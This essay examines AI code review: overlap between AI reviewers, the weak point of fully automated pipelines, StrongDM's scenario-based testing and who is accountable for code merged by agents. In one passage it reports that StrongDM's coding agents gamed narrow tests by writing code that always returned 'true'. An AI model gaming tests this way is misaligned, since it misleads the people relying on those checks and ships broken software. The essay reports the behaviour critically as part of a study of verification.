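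People need to check findings partly because acting on a false one can do damage. A commenter on LWN (2026), discussing the Linux kernel review tool Sashiko, pointed out that if a reviewer catches half the bugs but its other comments lead developers to introduce twice as many, the code gets worse. Nothing suggests that Sashiko does this, but its catch rate alone doesn't rule it out.

Osmani recommends running at least one AI reviewer on everything and two different ones where mistakes would be serious. The main evidence is an engineer's trial of four AI review products on 146 pull requests. Of the 617 places in the code that they flagged, 93.4% were flagged by only one product. Osmani takes this as proof that different reviewers find different bugs.

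Osmani's other figures make that doubtful. In one benchmark, two of the products from the trial caught 82% and 44% of the bugs, so both must have caught at least 26% of them. In the trial, only about 41 places drew comments from more than one product. If the benchmark rates applied there and both products flagged the same line for the same bug, the 617 places could include at most about 160 real bugs. If not, either the catch rates don't carry over to other code or the products flagged different lines for the same bug. In each case, the low overlap is weaker evidence than it looks that the products complement each other.

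### Working without human review

In *My Robot Army*, Bronsdon (2026) tells most programmers to stop reading code. In Bronsdon's process, an agent writes a change and runs automated checks, including tests. Models from a different family then review it. A lead model, usually Claude Opus 5.5, verifies their findings, reruns everything on the exact final version and decides whether the change is ready. Bronsdon steps in only for exceptions and judgement calls, but would keep people reading code whose failure could threaten lives or critical infrastructure. A company that sells memory software for agents sponsors Bronsdon's newsletter, and Bronsdon has consulted for a company whose service the process uses.

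The process uses automated checks to remove known failures before any model gives an opinion, and the final rerun means the results apply to the version that ships. It is weakest when no reviewer raises a finding about a change, because the lead model then has nothing specific to verify. Opus 5.5 accepted most of the wrong changes in BOBA-Bench. Bronsdon acknowledges that different model families can make the same mistake.

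A thorough test suite that predates the code makes a large difference. Willison describes how Jarred Sumner of Anthropic used Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from one programming language to another in 11 days. The change added more than a million lines, far too many for anyone to review properly. But Bun's existing test suite, with a million checks, didn't depend on the language Bun was written in, so Sumner could run it on the new version. Models also reviewed the code, and Sumner read their output and corrected the process when something went wrong. Claude Code began using the new version in June, and by Sumner's account "barely anyone noticed". Most of the assurance probably came from the existing tests, which a team building something new wouldn't have.

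*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a team whose rules forbid people from writing or reviewing code. McCarthy is the technology chief of StrongDM, which sells software that controls access to company systems. At first, the team's agents cheated on narrow tests, for example by writing code that always returned "true". The team therefore began describing whole tasks that a user might want to complete, which it calls scenarios and often stores outside the codebase. A model then estimates what share of the program's runs through these scenarios would satisfy the user.

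The scenarios need other companies' services, such as Slack and Google Docs, so the team had agents build working imitations of them. It can now run thousands of scenarios an hour, including failures that would be dangerous to cause on the real services. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software without even looking at the code*, Willison (2026), who visited the three-person team, compares this to hiring outside testers.

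This is much closer to verification than an approval based on reading the code, because the result depends on what the software does. But it still assumes that the model judges correctly and that the imitations are accurate. McCarthy doesn't report how often the model is wrong about whether a user would be satisfied. And if an agent misunderstood Slack's documentation, the same mistake could appear in both the product and the imitation, and every scenario would pass. The team reduced that risk by requiring its imitations to work with popular software libraries written for the real services, which is a good independent check, at least of the features those libraries use.

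The method is also expensive. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on model use, and Willison finds the approach far less interesting if it really costs that much. The StrongDM team has replaced reading code with a large investment in other checks, as has Stannard, who rarely reads a parser's code but thinks most projects should not copy this.

### Disagreements about facts

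An experiment could settle part of the disagreement between Bronsdon and Depierre. Researchers would give people and models the same finished changes by coding agents, some of them faulty, and record how many faulty changes each approved, how many correct ones each rejected, and how long each took. Depierre asks for more research of this kind on people, and BOBA-Bench has measured the error rates for models. Until someone tests both on the same code, nobody can say with much confidence whether replacing a hurried human reviewer with a model makes approvals more or less reliable.

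Engineers also disagree about how often two models miss the same fault. Osmani expects a loop of models that write, review and judge code to have "broadly correlated blind spots", while Bronsdon relies on a second model family to reduce them. Both can be right, because a second model can avoid some of the first one's blind spots and share others. The team behind OpenAI's reviewer takes a middle position, treating the reviewer as one layer of protection and warning people not to rely on it alone.

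### Disagreements about risk and responsibility

Two engineers who agreed on every error rate could still want different amounts of review. If 5% of the changes a model approves are wrong, and people would catch half of those faults by carefully reviewing each approved change for an hour, they would spend 40 hours per fault caught. That time would be well spent on a payment system, where one fault might take weeks of work to fix and lose customers a lot of money, but wasted on a prototype that nobody uses.

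Osmani bases the amount of human review on how much damage a failure would do, how long the code will last and how many people need to understand it. A programmer working alone with no users can reasonably let models do almost all the reviewing, but a team maintaining a large product should keep people reviewing the parts that could hurt someone. Harjot Gill, the head of CodeRabbit, told Kerner that changes to payments, permissions or databases should go to an engineer who owns that area, and that most of CodeRabbit's own low-risk changes ship without human review. Gill has an interest in saying so, but the principle applies whichever product does the reviewing.

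Engineers disagree partly about which danger is worse. In a passage Willison quotes, the engineer Charity Majors argues that enthusiasts rightly fear losing to faster competitors, and skeptics rightly fear systems that nobody understands. A company can't use better measurements of reviewers to decide which to fear more, or what risks it may ask other people to accept. Willison accepts unread code in a personal tool, where a bug hurts only its author, but considers it grossly irresponsible to build software for others without looking at the code or caring about its quality. This is one reason Willison feels guilty about leaving production code unread.

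Responsibility is a separate question. LeadDev asked who is accountable when one AI agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Of the respondents, 48% named the person who requested the change, 14% named the person who approved it, and 38% named neither. Osmani would hold whoever clicks "merge" responsible, but in LeadDev's scenario nobody clicks it. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* argues that rules like StrongDM's reverse the usual way of assigning responsibility for software, and that existing regulation isn't ready for this.

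Naming a person responsible for code doesn't make it more likely to be correct unless that person then has it checked better. CodeRabbit tries to encourage this by counting the defects each engineer introduces. Engineers who ship risky changes without asking for a review must have their changes reviewed by a person until their record improves. The scheme depends on noticing defects, and only 22% of respondents in LeadDev's survey said their organizations track defects that reach production.
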